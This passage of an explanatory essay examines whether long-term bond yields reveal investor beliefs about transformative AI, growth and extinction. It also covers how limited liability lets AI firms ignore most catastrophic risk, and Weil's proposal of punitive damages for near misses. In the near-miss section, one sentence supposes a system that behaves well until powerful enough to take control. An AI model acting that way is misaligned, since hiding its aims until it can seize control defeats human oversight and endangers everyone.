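Chow and colleagues tested the part of the theory that concerns growth. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real rates were higher, growth over the following 10 to 20 years tended to be higher. These periods overlap heavily, and the oldest series begins only in 1985, so there are few independent observations. They also used professional forecasts for 89 countries and found that real rates were higher when forecasters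 expected faster growth.

The paper's analysis of extinction relies on earlier research into how the risk of death affects saving. The comparison is imperfect because extinction would leave no heirs. People who expect to die may keep saving for their children, so extinction risk could reduce saving more than personal risk does.

In the forum post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. According to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), a 2026 version of the paper keeps the central claim that both rapid growth and extinction risk would raise long-term rates. They report that policymakers at the US Federal Reserve have also debated how AI will affect rates.

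Uncertainty could also explain low rates, because it gives people a reason to save, and more saving pushes rates down. People who think AI might make them rich but might also cost them their jobs have a reason to save in case they lose their jobs. Fear of a disaster that people would survive can also lower rates. If AI wrecked the economy but governments still paid their debts, a safe bond would be worth more than usual, so investors who feared this would accept a lower rate. The prospect of a permanent loss of human control could therefore lower rates or raise them, depending on whether investors expected people to still own anything afterwards.

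### Bond yields when new models come out

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how bond yields changed around the release of major AI models. If investors take transformative AI seriously, a new model should change their expectations and therefore the price of long-term bonds, even government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

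The study's first version covered AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around the release dates, whereas one would expect them to rise if new models made investors more confident of explosive growth or more afraid of extinction.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a July 2026 update of the study, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 points for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline often began before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

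The update also classifies a release as good news about AI progress if forecasters on Metaculus then expected general AI sooner, and as bad news if they expected it later. Yields fell mainly around the good-news releases. They fell less around the bad-news releases, by an amount too small to distinguish from chance.

In a simple model, the average release made investors lower either their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the annual chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 points. The second reading is hard to accept for all 30 releases, because together they would have lowered that estimate by nearly three points. Investors would have had to start with an estimate of about 3% a year, or 26% over a decade, unless other news kept raising it between releases.

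Economists have proposed several other explanations. The first is about who gains from AI. Maresca (2025) argued that people would compete to build up wealth before AI arrived, and that this could push interest rates up. His later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models growth rising from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain how the safe rate could fall while growth rises. If the gains go to shareholders, the households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may expect to be poorer, and so save more.

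The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that investors may instead expect faster growth to make government debt easier to repay. Lower yields would then mean they had become slightly more optimistic. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fall after companies release closed models but rise after they release open ones, which anyone can download. That is difficult to explain if investors care only about how fast AI is improving.

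Other events move the same bonds. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) reports big jumps in real yields after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and after the war between the United States and Iran began. Andrews and Farboodi check that no single release explains their result and control for other economic news, but 30 dates is a small sample for detecting changes of a tenth of a percentage point.

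Comparing the prices of two assets gives a partial test for doom and bliss. If the chance of extinction before 2036 rises from zero to 10%, a bond that pays $100 in 2036 and a claim to a company's dividends in 2036 each lose about 10% of their value, so the ratio of their prices stays the same. If the ratio changes, investors must have changed their minds about something else, such as what the economy will be like if people survive. The test still cannot distinguish doom from bliss.

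### Why being right about extinction pays so little

Markets normally correct a mistaken price because people who notice the mistake can profit from it. Someone who thinks investors underestimate extinction risk can bet that long-term interest rates will rise, but the bet makes usable money only if other investors come to share the fear before extinction occurs.

The alternative is to borrow and spend the money now. Suppose someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction within ten years borrows $10,000 for ten years at a real rate of 2%. They will owe about $12,200, but they see only a 90% chance of being alive to repay it, so their expected repayment is about $11,000. In effect, they borrow at about 0.9% a year instead of 2%. The discount is modest, and they get it only if they want to spend the money now and a bank will lend it without collateral. Someone who hopes to help prevent extinction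 may prefer to keep their savings for that purpose.

Investors who correctly predict extinction put little pressure on prices because they won't be alive to profit. Those who correctly predict explosive growth have a better bet, although the money will be worth less to them if everyone else is rich too.

Low long-term real rates are reasonable evidence that investors as a group do not assign a high probability to explosive growth soon, because under the simple theory such a belief would raise rates by many percentage points. They provide almost no evidence about whether investors see a 0.5% chance of extinction within ten years, because that belief would change rates by only 0.05 points, about half the average movement around a model release. Even a clear signal would show only what investors believe, and most of them have no special knowledge of whether developers can control advanced AI.

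### Limited liability

The owners of a limited liability company can lose what they have invested, but creditors and victims usually cannot claim the owners' other property. This encourages investment in ordinary businesses. It also means a company cannot pay for harm greater than its own value.

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs an AI system with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but if the disaster happens, the firm can lose only its own $1 trillion. Its expected loss is therefore at most $10 billion, and everyone else bears at least $990 billion of the expected harm.

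If the system earns an expected profit of $50 billion, running it is worth $40 billion to the firm and costs the world $950 billion. A safety measure that halves the risk is worth $500 billion to the world but only $5 billion to the firm, so owners who care only about money will reject it if it costs more than $5 billion. Stricter liability rules would not help, because the firm already stands to lose everything it has.

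The people who run the firm would also be at risk if the harm included their deaths. If the firm has 10,000 employees and each values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000, they have another $1 billion at stake. That raises the firm's share of the expected harm from 1% to about 1.1%.

Kolt (2023), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, agrees with Jones that AI companies do not bear the full cost of the risks they impose on others. Limited liability is one reason, and competition between developers can strengthen the effect.

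### Punitive damages for near misses

Nobody can sue after extinction, and few people could collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupted the company responsible. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed making AI companies pay for these risks earlier, when a smaller accident shows that something much worse could have happened. A court would make the company compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophic risk it had taken. Weil would make the punitive damages largest when the precautions needed to prevent the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

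Suppose the $1 trillion firm runs a system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. It could pay only 1% of that harm, so it ignores about $1 billion of expected loss. If a near miss is 1,000 times as likely as the catastrophe, its probability is 1 in 100. A penalty of about $100 billion for a near miss would make the firm's expected costs match the expected harm. The firm would also have a reason to find the cheapest way to make the system safer, without a regulator having to work out which precautions it should take.

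Courts could impose the penalty only after a near miss, and a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control might never cause one. The penalty could also encourage companies to hide accidents that engineers elsewhere could learn from, unless the law punished concealment even more severely.

A court would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can do reliably. If one jury believed the worried forecasters' estimate of 20% and another believed the skeptics' 0.12%, the first would award more than 160 times as much for the same accident. A company that could not predict the penalty would not know how much to spend on avoiding it.

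Weil's proposal would also require a substantial change in American law. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, punitive damages would normally have to stay below $100 million, a thousandth of what the example requires.

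Even with that change, the method works only for risks that are small compared with the firm's wealth. In the original example, the firm has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and ignores $990 billion of expected harm. If there is a 50% chance of a near miss first, the penalty for the near miss would have to be about $2 trillion, twice what the firm is worth. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance so that victims could collect more than a company owns, but no insurer could cover awards of that size for several companies at once. To make a developer take so large a risk into account, a government would have to act before any accident, for example by taxing the system, requiring a license or forbidding its use.
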